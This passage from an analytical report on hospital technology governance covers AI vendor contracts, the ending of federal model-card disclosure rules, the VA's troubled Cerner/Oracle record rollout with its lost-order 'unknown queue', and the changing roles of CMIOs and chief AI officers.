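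A single supplier can also simplify accountability, because the hospital has only one company to call when something goes wrong. When two companies' products fail together, each can blame the other. If the woman with the swollen calf gets a bad reply because the draft left out her earlier clot, an outside AI company could say that it never received that history from the record, and the EHR vendor could say that the model failed to use it.

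But the vendor is accountable only if the contract makes it so. After the Michigan test, Epic said each hospital had to set its own threshold. A vendor's product may also contain another company's. Epic built its first message drafting tool on OpenAI's models, which it accessed through Microsoft, so a change at either company could alter the drafts.

The stronger objection is that an EHR vendor has three conflicting roles. It builds the model, controls how easily rival models can get the data, and supplies much of the evidence that its own model works. A vendor with a weak model may keep customers that a startup could lose, because better models are harder to connect. Outside tests found that one of five Epic models performed about as well as the company had reported, while others did much worse, and a hospital with no alternative installed had nothing to compare them with.

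Bundled AI also makes it harder for hospitals to switch record vendors. A hospital that trains Epic's second sepsis model on its own patients' data, chooses thresholds for each unit and teaches nurses how to respond would have to repeat much of that work with another vendor.

Outside models are becoming easier to connect to health records. *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) reports that ChatGPT for Healthcare, OpenAI's product for health organizations, gained an integration with Epic in September 2026. ONC expects more such connections. Its new certification rule favors FHIR, a standard that lets different programs request data from a record in the same format. The rule also mentions combining FHIR with a newer protocol for giving information to language models.

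Connections like these reduce a hospital's dependence on one company's model much more than its dependence on the record, since an outside model still needs the EHR to supply the chart. They also bring back the problem of two companies blaming each other, unless the hospital keeps a log of exactly what the record sent and what the model returned.

Many hospitals would probably do best to use the vendor's tool by default for low-risk work, such as summarizing a visit, and to test at least one outside rival before buying anything that affects diagnosis or treatment. In the blind comparison of replies to cancer patients, clinicians clearly preferred a hospital's own Gemini system to Epic's drafts. The test was small, but a hospital that never ran such a comparison would not know whether another tool was better than its vendor's.

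### The end of the federal disclosure rule

Since January 2025, federal rules have required EHR developers with certified decision support to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply, including who built and paid for it, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs, and how the developer will maintain it. People often call this disclosure a model card. The duty covers any predictive tool the developer supplies as part of its certified product, even if another company built it, according to ONC's *Decision Support Interventions*. It does not cover a model that a hospital buys and connects without the EHR developer's involvement.

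That requirement ends on December 28, 2026. ONC's HTI-5 rule, published in October, removes it along with the developers' duty to manage the tools' risks. The rule cuts 14 of the certification program's 60 criteria, revises seven, and delays a decision on changing the information blocking rules (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). ONC expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The EHR Association (2026), which represents the vendors, welcomed several of the changes.

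ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Most commenters opposed the change. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) accepts ONC's first point but responds, as some commenters did, that the cards mainly served the hospital teams that buy and oversee software. Many decision support tools are outside the FDA's review of medical devices, so only the discrimination rule remains for those tools.

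The critics are right that the committees deciding whether to switch on a model needed the information more than a nurse on a night shift, who has no time to read about training data. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1* describes several large academic medical centers adopting the model card format for their own AI programs, so at least some institutions found it useful.

HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) shows, however, that the rule required developers to describe outside validation, fairness in outside data, and studies of the tool's effect on patients only "when available". A vendor whose model nobody had independently tested could leave those entries blank and still comply, and the blanks would help only hospitals that checked for them.

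### What an AI contract should secure

Nonalgorithmic suggests that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and ask for them again with every model update. This is a good start, because vendors have already prepared the documents for existing tools. But the vendor is describing its own product, so a hospital also needs the means to check the description and act on what it finds.

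| Right | What the contract should include |
|---|---|
| Test access | The hospital can run the tool silently on its own patients before launch and after every update, bring in outside experts, and publish the results |
| Logs | The hospital receives a record of each output, the data behind it, the model version, and what the user did next, in a form it can analyze |
| Notice of model changes | The vendor tells a named person in advance, describes the change, and keeps the old version running long enough for a comparison |
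| Freedom to report faults | Staff can share screenshots, errors and test results with other hospitals, researchers, regulators and patients |
| Exit | The hospital can turn off the tool without losing the record or paying a penalty, and can take its data, settings and logs with it |

Medicare's WISeR pilot, in which AI companies help decide whether to approve treatments in advance, shows how useful logs can be. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests the AI had not. The vendors earn part of their pay from the savings on denials, so they had little reason to volunteer this figure. It became public because Medicare kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to get them.

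Advance notice of changes is harder to get for language models than for a sepsis score, because the companies that run the models regularly retire old versions. A vendor may be unable to promise that a model will stay available for years, but it can promise 60 days' notice and let the hospital switch the tool off at no cost if the new version fails testing.

Hospitals should ask for the right to report faults even though federal law already protects users of certified records. That protection comes from a condition on developers of certified products, and an AI startup that sells only a chatbot may have no certified product.

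The contract should also divide liability according to control. The vendor would be liable for defects in the model and for faults it knew about and did not disclose, and the hospital for the thresholds it chose and for how its staff used the tool. A vendor may charge more for accepting these terms, but a hospital that signs a hold harmless clause takes on the cost of the vendor's mistakes.

Few hospitals can get all of these terms alone. A rural hospital with 40 beds will not get Epic to rewrite its standard contract, though it might do better by negotiating as part of a group of hospitals. A hospital has the most influence before it signs the contract for its EHR, and almost none in the middle of a ten-year contract. But AI tools are often optional additions, so even a hospital that cannot credibly threaten to leave its EHR can decline to buy one. The tool's future accountable owner should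 read its contract before the hospital signs, because they will later need the logs, the notices and the right to turn the tool off.

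## The US Department of Veterans Affairs' replacement record system

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) cares for more than 9 million veterans at about 170 medical centers, so it should have had more bargaining power than almost any hospital when it contracted for a new EHR in 2018. Eight years later, 19 of those centers use the new system, and the ceiling on the vendor's contract has risen from $10 billion to $27 billion. At the first hospital to launch, the software sent more than 11,000 orders to a list that the ordering doctors could not see.

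### Why the VA gave up its own software

The VA's old record system, VistA, grew out of software modules the department launched in 1978. *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* (Harris, 2026), written on behalf of Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the case for replacing VistA. The system is costly to maintain and poorly suited to exchanging records with the military and with private doctors who treat veterans. The VA had tried to modernize it three times since 2001 and abandoned each attempt because of poor planning, high costs or missing functions.

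In June 2017 the secretary of veterans affairs announced that the VA would replace its record system with the Cerner system that the Department of Defense was installing. Veterans come to the VA with an earlier military record, which staff using a separate system have to transfer and reconcile with the new one. A shared system would hold both. This was a sensible reason to choose Cerner, but the military had only begun its own rollout that year, at four sites in Washington State, so the VA committed itself before anyone knew how well the software worked across military hospitals.

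The VA signed the contract in May 2018 and planned to launch the system in phases over a decade. The $10 billion ceiling covered only Cerner's work. By March 2025 the VA had committed $13.84 billion to the whole program, including $5.85 billion for Cerner's contract. The rest was for computers and networks, program management and the VA's own health and technology staff. Only six sites were using the system by then, though some of the money was presumably for preparing later ones.

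### Where Spokane's orders went

The system first launched on October 24, 2020, at the Mann-Grandstaff VA Medical Center in Spokane, Washington. The VA's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), a watchdog with legal authority to review the department's programs, later investigated orders that went missing there. Its report, *The New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022), explains how this happened.

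Suppose a psychiatrist wants to see a patient again in four weeks. The psychiatrist orders the appointment and picks a clinic from a menu that lists every location at the hospital, but Cerner had linked only some of them to that type of order. If the psychiatrist picks one of the others, the software accepts the order, shows it as complete and files it in a list called the unknown queue. No scheduler receives it, so nobody calls the patient. VistA was safer in this respect because it warned doctors about an invalid order and would not let them sign it.

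Patients were the first to notice the lost orders, when some asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. Four days after the launch, a radiology technician reported lost orders to Cerner's help desk. The next day the help desk found more than 2,000 of them, dating from the switch from VistA.

Even after this discovery, the hospital's staff could not open the queue, so a Cerner employee sent them a daily report, and they canceled and reentered each order by hand. Cerner removed the unlinked locations from the menu in September 2021 and added a warning for doctors in February 2022. VA staff could not run their own report of the queue until March 2022, more than 16 months after the technician's complaint.

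By June 2021 the software had failed to deliver 8,531 radiology orders and 2,512 other orders at Spokane. VA clinicians reviewed 1,286 cases and found that patients were harmed in 149. They classed the harm as major in two cases, moderate in 52 and minor in 95. Minor harm involved no injury, extended stay or extra care, so the 54 major and moderate cases are a better count of those with serious consequences.

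One of the major cases involved a homeless man at risk of suicide. His psychiatrist ordered a follow-up visit in four weeks, but the order went to the unknown queue. Six weeks after his first appointment, he called a crisis line with a plan to kill himself and was then admitted to a psychiatric ward. The follow-up visit might not have prevented the crisis, but it would have given his psychiatrist a chance to anticipate it.

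Donald Remy, then the VA's deputy secretary, disputed the total, arguing that the radiology orders came from walk-in patients and should not count as unfilled. VA OIG replied that radiology staff still had to deal with each one. Even if Remy was right, 2,512 other orders had gone to the wrong place, and all three cases that VA OIG describes in detail involved missed appointments rather than scans.

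### Who knew about the queue

Cerner had known about the queue for years. Its customers were discussing problems with it on the company's help forum as early as 2014. One VA physician wrote to Remy that the company "seemingly waited until we stumbled upon them."

The two sides disagree about whether Cerner told the VA about the queue before the launch. The company said a VA leader had approved it in January 2020. Remy cited minutes of a meeting that month and a Cerner workshop in Kansas City at which VA staff had discussed it. But the VA leader and their supervisor told inspectors they had known nothing about it, and the VA's program office could not produce the email that supposedly recorded the approval. A Cerner vice president whom the company had put forward as its expert on the queue did not know of any warning to that office.

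Both accounts could be partly true. Someone may have mentioned the queue at a workshop without anyone realizing that a person in Spokane would have to read it every day. In June 2020, GAO recommended that the VA describe its local workshops more clearly so that the right clinicians would take part. GAO was not referring to the Kansas City workshop, but the same weakness could explain how the VA discussed the queue and still launched unprepared. Harris reports that the recommendation was still open in August 2026.

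Remy also defended the queue as a failsafe that catches orders the software cannot deliver. He said hospital leaders in the Pacific Northwest opposed removing it once they knew how to use it. This defense is fair, since the queue protects patients as long as someone reads it. Remy said each new site would name one person to do that, with two backups. Nobody had that job in Spokane when the system launched, and Remy called the resulting backlog a "shared failure" of the VA and Cerner.

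An AI tool that sorts referrals or patient messages could fail in the same way if it sets aside those it cannot classify while the sender sees a normal confirmation. Before launch, a hospital should ask the vendor where those cases go and assign someone to read them.

### Six parties with partial authority

Nobody at the VA could both see the lost orders and correct the software that was losing them.

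| Party | What they could see | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors in Spokane | An order that looked complete | The order itself, once someone told them it was lost |
| Hospital managers | Cerner's daily list, and their own report from March 2022 | Which staff cleared the list |
| VA patient safety staff | Results of the chart reviews | The ranking of hazards and requests for fixes |
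| Cerner | The queue, and other customers' complaints about it | The menu, the warning and the links between orders and locations |
| Program office | Detailed reports of harm by December 2021 | Launch preparations and system maintenance |
| Deputy secretary | Figures on harm by November 2021 | The VA's response to the vendor |

The hospital did much of the work that Cerner's design created. VA staff spent roughly 1,050 hours reviewing the orders in the queue and acting on them. One Spokane leader thought Cerner should monitor the queue because the company's order design was "a set up for clinician failure." In May 2022, another VA leader complained that Cerner expected the VA to "prove every single hole is truly a hole."

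The patient safety team knew the most about the risk but had little influence on the schedule. It identified 60 safety concerns and presented them in December 2021, ranking the unknown queue among the three most dangerous. The VA had paused new launches that year to review the program, but it launched the system at Walla Walla, Washington, in March 2022. Audacy reported that Senator Patty Murray had called for a halt shortly beforehand. The VA launched at three more sites by the end of June.

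The people in charge also kept changing. The VA replaced the program's leadership after its 2021 review and renamed the office. Oracle bought Cerner in June 2022. Healthcare Dive described Neil Evans as the program's acting executive director in December 2025, and the witness list for the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *VA Accountability and Transparency* (2026) gives his title as executive director. New leaders can admit their predecessors' mistakes more easily than their own, but after this turnover, nobody now running the program is accountable for the decision to launch in Spokane with no one reading the queue.

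### What the inspectors added

The VA's own staff found the queue, reviewed the charts and classified the harm. VA OIG credits them with this work but did not independently check their data. Senior officials therefore had the information but did not pass it on to Congress.

Before a hearing in November 2021, VA staff prepared a reference document for Remy. It listed two major, 21 moderate and 185 minor harms from safety events involving the new record system, but he did not mention patient harm in his testimony. In April 2022 the program's executive director told Congress there was no "evidence that it has harmed any patients," although VA staff had sent the director details of such harm four months earlier. Remy's written reply to the inspectors described the harm only as possible.

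On June 23, 2022, the executive director told the inspectors that the work was complete and that the queue held 28 orders on average. The inspectors had run the report themselves that morning and found 522. They had found 206 five weeks earlier, so the backlog was growing as more sites launched. The executive director's figure may differ from theirs because it covered fewer sites. In his reply, Remy gives 28 as Cerner's average for Spokane alone in May, while the inspectors had counted orders at several medical centers. If that explains the difference, the program office was judging the whole rollout by a vendor's figure for the hospital with the most practice at clearing the queue.

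VA OIG could do this because it had its own access to the record, could search officials' emails, and could publish over the department's objections. Remy accused it of "material errors or omissions" in a draft. VA OIG softened some wording, for example by calling the queue an "element" of the software instead of a "dysfunction," but kept its findings.

Outside inspection was slow, however. VA OIG started this inspection in February 2022, 16 months after the technician's complaint, and published its report in July, after four more sites had launched the system. The office could recommend changes but not order them. Remy agreed to both recommendations and marked them complete, but the inspectors kept them open because his plans did not address what they had asked for.

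Inspectors can also receive late or inaccurate information. Two of the four Cerner employees they questioned did not respond until the draft had gone to the VA. A second report published the same day found that senior staff had given inspectors inaccurate information about training, according to Audacy's *Problems continue to plague VA electronic health record rollout, IG says*. An auditor who relies on managers' summaries may repeat their mistakes, so auditors need direct access to the data as much as they need independence.

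### The halt and the restart

The VA postponed further launches after June 2022, and in April 2023 it halted them because veterans and clinicians at the first five sites were still reporting problems. Those sites had 360 major incidents, including outages and severe slowdowns, according to findings by the VA's Office of Inspector General quoted in *VA watchdog lists EHR modernization as a major management challenge* (2026). The inspectors mainly blamed the 2018 contract for the VA's weak control over such incidents. During the halt, which the VA called a "reset," it renegotiated the contract and worked on the sites that already had the system.

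The VA made one exception to the halt, in North Chicago, where it runs a medical center with the military. The new system launched there in March 2024. That same month, VA OIG published *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024), which described pharmacy staff in Columbus struggling to manage drugs safely with the new system. The incident reports it analyzed ended in March 2023, just before the halt, so they cannot show whether the reset helped.

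In December 2024 the VA announced that it would start again in Michigan, and the following March it added nine more sites.

| Launch | Sites |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | Spokane |
| March–June 2022 | Walla Walla, Columbus, Roseburg, White City |
| March 2024 | North Chicago |
| Spring 2026 | Ann Arbor, Battle Creek, Detroit, Saginaw |
| June 2026 | Chillicothe, Cincinnati, Dayton, Fort Thomas |
| August 2026 | Fort Wayne, Indianapolis, Marion |
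| Fall 2026 | Anchorage, Cleveland |

The VA plans 26 launches in 2027 and wants to finish by 2031. That would leave about 125 sites for the four years after 2027, or about 31 a year.

### The department's case and the auditors' reply

VA leaders say the reset worked. Secretary Doug Collins said in November that Anchorage and Cleveland "had no problems at all" (Will, 2026, *Here’s how Congress, stakeholders are preparing for Oracle execs to testify*). Collins credits the VA's decision to standardize about 90% of the product across its medical centers. The VA now also launches the system at neighboring hospitals together so they can share staff and experience.

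GAO's findings support part of this case. Harris confirms that the VA has launched the system at several sites with no critical or high-severity faults left over from testing, as GAO had asked in 2021. The VA has also set targets for all nine of its measures of the system's performance. GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* (November 2026) reports that, according to VA officials, the four Michigan hospitals were generally meeting their targets. The officials took this to mean that the hospitals could serve veterans about as well as before.

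But these results come from the VA itself, and its survey of users was unfinished. A hospital can see as many patients as before and still lose some of their orders. Collins also spoke less than three months after the Anchorage and Cleveland launches. In Spokane, the VA did not start reviewing the lost orders for harm until eight months after launch.

Standardizing menus across hospitals lets Oracle fix a fault everywhere at once, but it also means that a fault in the shared design affects every hospital. Finding faults early therefore matters more than it did when the VA was launching the system at one or two sites at a time.

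The auditors' other main complaint is that nobody outside the VA can check what the program will cost. The published estimates cover different things, so they are hard to compare.

| Date | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $10 billion | Ceiling on the vendor's contract |
| 2022 | $49.8 billion | Independent estimate for 13 years of rollout and 15 years of upkeep |
| September 2025 | $37.2 billion | VA estimate for the rollout through 2031 |
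| August 2026 | $27 billion | New ceiling on the vendor's contract |
| September 2026 | About $48 billion | VA estimate for the rollout and upkeep |
| November 2026 | $56.5 billion | VA estimate, for which auditors were still awaiting the supporting records |

The last figure comes from *VA raised Oracle's contract cap to $27B* (Oliverio, 2026). Democratic committee staff told Will that the VA "never showed their math" for its 2025 estimate and never said that nearly $27 billion of it would go to Oracle.

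Members of both parties objected to the new ceiling. In 2022 Oracle's Mike Sicilia told the Senate that the company would absorb the cost of "performance or workflow" problems above $10 billion (Will 2026, *Inside the bipartisan backlash to the $27 billion VA-Oracle EHRM contract*). Republican congressman Derrick Van Orden said Sicilia had lied. Contracting documents attribute the increase to unexpected complexity, changes made for individual sites and the faster schedule. Oracle's promise would cover some of those costs but probably not all, and without a breakdown Congress cannot tell how much Oracle should be paying. Sicilia testified under subpoena in November, and Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, is due before a House committee on December 10.

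The VA plans to launch the system in St. Louis in 2027 despite concerns about patient safety there (St. Louis American, *VA moving ahead with records overhaul*, 2026). A former Oracle employee says the company laid her off for warning that poor training and unresolved clinical problems could put veterans at risk (Oliverio, *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims*, 2026). This is one person's allegation, but Congress should investigate it because the vendor's staff may know about faults that the VA has not found. Collins has also acknowledged that when the VA bought the product, it knew the product did not fully meet the federal law on accessibility for people with disabilities (Will, *VA secretary*, 2026).

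Deputy Secretary Paul Lawrence called people with concerns about the Cleveland launch "very present-level luddites." Such ridicule from a senior official is risky, since a technician's complaint led to the discovery of the unknown queue. Staff who expect ridicule will probably report fewer problems, and the VA's figures will then make its hospitals look better than they are.

Collins says he has no choice of vendor: "This is what we use now." He is probably right, given the cost of switching, but the VA can still choose how fast to roll out the system. By November it had yet to fully carry out 11 of GAO's 18 recommendations, down from 14 in August. It still lacked a schedule covering all the work, which it would need to judge whether 26 launches in a year are realistic.

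In May 2023, GAO recommended that the VA revive its plans for an independent assessment of how the record works in live hospitals. The VA agreed, but as of August 2026 it had not done so. For patients, this is probably the most important of GAO's recommendations. An assessor from outside the program could place test orders of every common type at one of the Michigan hospitals and check whether each one reaches the right clinic or laboratory. This test would probably have exposed the unknown queue within days. The VA could run it before the first launch of 2027 and give the results to Congress and the program office at the same time.

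## From chief medical information officer to chief AI officer

In Spokane, software was losing clinicians' orders, and only engineers, who did not treat patients, could correct it. Hospitals created the post of chief medical information officer (CMIO) to connect clinicians and engineers. The job began as informal help from a doctor who was interested in computers and has become an executive position, but a third of CMIOs still have no budget. Health systems are now appointing chief AI officers, and they could easily repeat the mistake of making someone responsible for a problem without giving them the power to fix it.

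### How the CMIO post developed

Early order entry projects depended on physician champions, practicing doctors who adopted the software first and encouraged colleagues to use it. Some hospitals paid champions for 20% or 50% of their time and others paid nothing, according to HealthExec's 2011 article *The Physicians Voice in IT*. Andy Spooner, then the CMIO at Cincinnati Children's Hospital, recalled an unpaid champion who did outstanding work, but he thought that funding the job for a set period would at least let everyone know who had it. Healthcare Innovation reported that standalone community hospitals struggled to spare even 20% of one physician's time.

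The first CMIOs often had little more power than the champions. Texas Health Resources hired Ferdinand Velasco, a surgeon, as its first CMIO in 2002. In Health Data Management's *The Rise of the CMIO*, he said he had "no operational responsibilities" at the start. He reported to the chief information officer (CIO), the executive who runs the IT department, and gave advice. He also set up a committee of physicians to help choose the software. When the new EHR launched four years later, nearly all the doctors used it, by his own account in The Hospitalist. Velasco gradually took charge of decision support, analytics and help for physicians, and by 2015 he oversaw 80 people as chief health information officer.

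Other hospitals followed a similar path. When Vanderbilt University Medical Center appointed its first two CMIOs in 2006, it announced that they would be part-time liaisons whose duties included helping to "promote adoption" of technology. A later CMIO there, Dara Mize, joined the health IT executive team and led a group of clinical directors, according to the medical center. UCHealth's CMIO took the title around 2007 because he was already doing the work, but he had no team until 2011, during the organization's third attempt at an EHR, he recalled in Healthcare Innovation's *CMIO 3.0*. Christopher Longhurst, who prepared Packard's order entry launch, went from champion to team leader once the EHR was in place, according to Health Data Management's *CIOs, CMIOs see change in roles as IT targets evolve*. By 2016, about 71% of hospitals and health systems employed a senior clinical IT leader,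 according to a HIMSS survey cited by Healthcare Dive.

Nurses use the record differently from doctors, so many hospitals also have a chief nursing information officer. The American Hospital Association defines this officer as someone who works with the nursing staff as a CMIO works with the medical staff. AMDIS, a society of physicians who work in informatics, and the recruiting firm WittKieffer surveyed more than 160 physician informatics leaders for *Navigating Change & Growth* (2025), and only 31% had nursing informatics among their duties. A hospital with a CMIO but no nursing counterpart may therefore have no executive whose job includes hearing about problems such as wristbands that will not scan.

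Some hospitals also train practicing doctors to change the EHR themselves. These "physician builders" can adjust an order set or an alert without explaining the problem to an analyst. At Parkview Health in Indiana, physician builders now refine Epic's AI tools, according to *Who will lead hospitals into the age of AI?* in Becker's Hospital Review. Involving practicing doctors also helped Vanderbilt's alert review.

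Doctors can also become board-certified in clinical informatics, as they can in cardiology. In the 2025 survey, 70% of the physician leaders were certified, though 29% had the certificate without any formal training in the subject. Another 21% had neither the certificate nor formal training. *The Case for the Anesthesiologist-Informaticist* counts leadership and change management among the field's core skills, so the specialty it describes is partly about getting colleagues to work in new ways. The certificate is good evidence of knowledge, but it gives its holder no authority over a hospital's software.

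### Joan Ash's "special people"

In the early 2000s, the informatics researcher Joan Ash and her colleagues visited five organizations to learn what made order entry succeed. They concluded that it depended on certain "special people". They found the same kinds of people when they later studied decision support, as *Recommended practices for computerized clinical decision support and knowledge management* describes:

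- champions, clinicians who are ahead of their colleagues in using technology
- opinion leaders, clinicians whose medical skill colleagues respect and who speak up for the system
- administrative leaders, managers without clinical training who have a clear idea of what the software could do
- clinical leaders, clinicians who hold management posts
- bridgers, usually people with clinical training who know enough about IT to teach users or work as analysts

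A CMIO often has to fill several of these roles at once. A hospital can appoint a clinical leader but not an opinion leader, whose influence comes from colleagues' respect. John Lee, an informatics physician in Illinois, therefore suggested asking doctors who they thought was the most astute and efficient clinician, then trying to recruit that person as CMIO, Healthcare Innovation reported in 2011. One person also cannot speak for everyone. *Lessons learned from implementation of computerized provider order entry*, a study of five community hospitals, stresses the value of separate champions for physicians, nurses and pharmacists, who take each group's concerns to management.

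No published study appears to link having a CMIO to patient outcomes. The closest research is about champions, and much of it is descriptive. *What is the extent of research on the characteristics, behaviors, and impacts* reviewed 42 articles on champions, including case studies of one or two hospital departments. One study in *The role of champions in the implementation of technology in healthcare services* consisted of interviews with 18 therapists. Research like this can show that people credited a champion with a project's success, but not that the project would have failed without one.

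A better study would be difficult because hospitals with a strong CMIO are probably larger and richer than those without one, and either advantage could explain better results. Packard had an active CMIO and its mortality fell, but much else changed there too. Until someone does that study, a hospital could judge its own CMIO by narrower results, such as how long it takes to fix a reported fault.

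### What CMIOs control

In several surveys, CMIOs usually said they reported to either the CIO or the chief medical officer (CMO), the executive who leads the medical staff. The 2011 figures below come from a survey of 74 AMDIS members conducted with the research firm Gartner, and the others come from AMDIS and WittKieffer.

| CMIO reports to | 2011 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIO | 47% | 32% | 50% |
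| CMO | 29% | 34% | 28% |
| Chief executive or chief operating officer | 19% | – | 4% |

The last figure for 2025 counts only chief executives. Only about 75 of that year's respondents were CMIOs, so the increase from 32% to 50% may be partly chance. AMDIS and WittKieffer interpret the increase as a sign that clinical and technical work are becoming more integrated. It could equally mean that more CMIOs now work for the executive whose projects they are supposed to question.

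CMIOs have mostly preferred to report to the CMO. In 2011 they said that a CMO was better able to change how doctors worked, and that reporting to one gave them a stronger position with physicians. But one CMIO who reported to both the CMO and the CIO told Healthcare Innovation that being in the IT department helped get things done, because the job came with staff and a budget. A CMIO who reports to the CMO may be freer to object to a project, while one who reports to the CIO is closer to the people who can fix it.

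Having a budget is a more direct test of authority than a reporting line. In 2025, 19% of CMIOs had their own budget, 40% had a budget within the IT budget, 8% had one elsewhere and 33% had none. Informatics leaders at smaller organizations typically lack a budget, according to the American Hospital Association's *What's Keeping Your Informatics Leaders Up at Night?*.

Even a CMIO with a budget may control only a small part of a project. In 2011, Michael McCoy was CMIO of Catholic Health East, which was spending more than $350 million on its clinical records program. McCoy managed about $2.5 million for a clinical team and consultants, while the CIO managed the direct IT budget.

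Suppose doctors testing a new order screen find that it hides a patient's kidney results, and the CMIO agrees that this is unsafe. Fixing it would take three analysts, a change from the vendor and a two-week delay. The CIO assigns the analysts, manages the vendor's contract and has promised the board a launch date. The CIO may also decide the CMIO's next raise. If the launch goes ahead, doctors will complain to the CMIO, who could not stop it.

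This weakness recurs throughout the CMIO's history. Velasco described it in his first years at Texas Health, and a respondent to the 2025 survey reported a significant effect on strategy but "minimal operational authority". In the same survey, 71% of physician informatics leaders wanted more influence over decisions, and only 54% said they had the resources they needed.

CMIOs do have some power, however. Half sit on their organization's executive team, 83% earn more than $350,000 a year, and 89% of the physician leaders surveyed were satisfied with their jobs. WittKieffer, which published the survey, earns money by recruiting these executives, so it has a reason to present the job as important and growing. Its report does not cover whether CMIOs can delay a launch or reject a vendor's contract, which would be better evidence of their power than their salaries are.

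St. Luke's Health System in Idaho combined the roles of chief information officer and chief medical information officer under one physician, Marc Chasin. He told Health Data Management in 2015 that knowing the cost and risk of each change helped him choose among competing requests, but also that he did not have enough time in a day to do it all. The arrangement gives the physician real authority, but it removes the colleague who might have argued for a delay.

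### How many health systems have a chief AI officer

Nobody has a reliable count of chief AI officers in health care. In Healthcare Innovation's *WittKieffer Execs on How the Chief AI Officer Role Is Evolving*, recruiters at WittKieffer said they found six in the country a few years ago and have the impression that the number has "more than quadrupled" since, which would mean at least 25. Becker's Hospital Review's *Which health systems have AI chiefs?* names ten people, two of them at Cedars-Sinai. Wicklund (2026), in *AI Is Everywhere in Healthcare*, reports that more than 50 major hospitals and health systems hired senior AI executives in 2025 alone and that about one in four now has a chief AI officer or equivalent, but gives no source for that share.

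The counts differ partly because hospitals use different titles. Half the people on the Becker's list are chiefs of both data and AI. Wicklund includes posts that hospitals have merged with the CIO's. Deepti Pandita, chief medical informatics and AI officer at UCI Health in California, leads both informatics and AI governance there, according to UCI Health's *Lessons learned while implementing artificial intelligence*. Sanford Health, a rural system, gave responsibility for AI and other new technology to a chief transformation officer. The American Hospital Association's *The C-Suite Rewrites the Org Chart* (2026) describes that post as a single point of accountability for the chief executive and board.

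The recruiters said that most chief AI officers report to the CIO and have a strong tie to the CMIO, though they warned that their sample was small. If they are right, many of the new officers start out reporting to the CIO, as half of today's CMIOs do.

The recruiters said leadership of AI is "all over the place" in organizations without a chief AI officer. A committee, the head of data or the CMIO may lead it. In the 2025 survey, 81% of those asked about their AI work were involved in governing AI, but only 29% of CMIOs were responsible for their organization's AI efforts. Many CMIOs therefore take part in decisions that are someone else's responsibility, or no single person's.

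### Complaints about AI spending in 2026

In September, Dyrda (2026), in *Health systems invest billions in AI*, reported that CMIOs, CMOs and chief nursing officers at major health systems thought investment in AI was outpacing strategic discipline, and that the gap was growing. Dyrda (2026), in *5 self-inflicted AI wounds health systems make*, also reported that clinical leaders saw repeated failures of strategy as a danger to patients as well as to financial returns. In August, UPMC (2026), a hospital system, published a survey with KLAS of more than two dozen health system leaders, which found significant gaps in strategy, validation, testing environments and ways of measuring success.

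Two dozen leaders are a small sample, and some of those complaining would gain influence if hospitals took their advice. But their complaint is consistent with how hospitals adopted the Epic sepsis model and with the CMIO's usual position. A CMIO who hears about a tool after the hospital has bought it can do little except help doctors cope with it.

### A separate officer, an enlarged CMIO role or a department

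Hospitals can choose among three main designs for who should run AI, but nobody has shown that one protects patients better than the others. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a 2026 review, notes how little evidence there is that any framework for governing AI in healthcare works. The comparison below is therefore a judgment based on how each design would distribute power and knowledge.

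| | Separate AI officer | Enlarged CMIO role | Clinical AI department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Dedicated time, but usually under the CIO | Already oversees alerts, often without a budget | Its own staff and a share of control over data |
| Expertise | Usually strong in AI, mixed in clinical work | Strong in clinical work, mixed in AI | Strong in both, if the hospital can hire enough people |
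| Conflict of interest | Expected to expand AI and to govern it | Expected to win doctors over to new software | Would judge models that its own staff built |

The best argument for a separate officer is that CMIOs have little time to take on AI. According to VCU Health in Virginia, its CIO, Ellen Wiegand, said that AI strategy cannot be an "other duty as assigned" for people who already have jobs. In the 2025 survey, 83% of physician informatics leaders said their responsibilities had grown over two years, and many described being asked to do more work with fewer resources.

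*Do health care organizations need a chief AI officer?* (Robeznieks, 2024) reports a concern from Brett Oliver, the CMIO of Baptist Health Medical Group in Kentucky, that everyone else will stop paying attention to AI if one officer is in charge of it. He imagines a vendor offering the staff who run a radiation machine an automatic AI upgrade in two weeks. If they assume the AI officer handles upgrades, nobody asks whether the hospital has tested it. His organization chose an oversight committee instead. His concern is a good reason to train staff and give each tool an accountable owner, but it does little to support choosing a committee, since committee members can just as easily assume that someone else is checking.

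Separate AI officers also vary in what they know. Cleveland Clinic hired its AI chief from the radio company SiriusXM, while UC San Diego Health chose Karandeep Singh, who had helped test Epic's sepsis model at Michigan. The recruiters said that someone from the technology industry will struggle with the nuances of healthcare and needs a strong CMIO as a partner. Kayser (2026) reported in *AI Chief* that Philip Payne, who trained in informatics and is chief health AI officer at BJC HealthCare and WashU Medicine, sees a "real danger" in ignoring research that goes back to the 1950s and 1960s.

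Enlarging the CMIO role keeps oversight of AI with someone who knows how doctors use the record. Pandita's criticism of AI chart summaries shows why that knowledge is useful. She said the summaries often draw on the whole chart and omit what a doctor most needs from the last visit, such as medication changes, new referrals and the follow-up plan. The doctor then has to reread the notes. A purely technical check could have passed the software because it was working as designed. The CMIO also typically oversees drug alerts, so one person could manage both those and any AI warnings.

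But adding AI to a CMIO's title does not give the CMIO a budget or a veto. A hospital that chooses this design should remove some of the CMIO's other duties, provide data scientists, and put in writing that the CMIO can postpone or turn off an AI tool.

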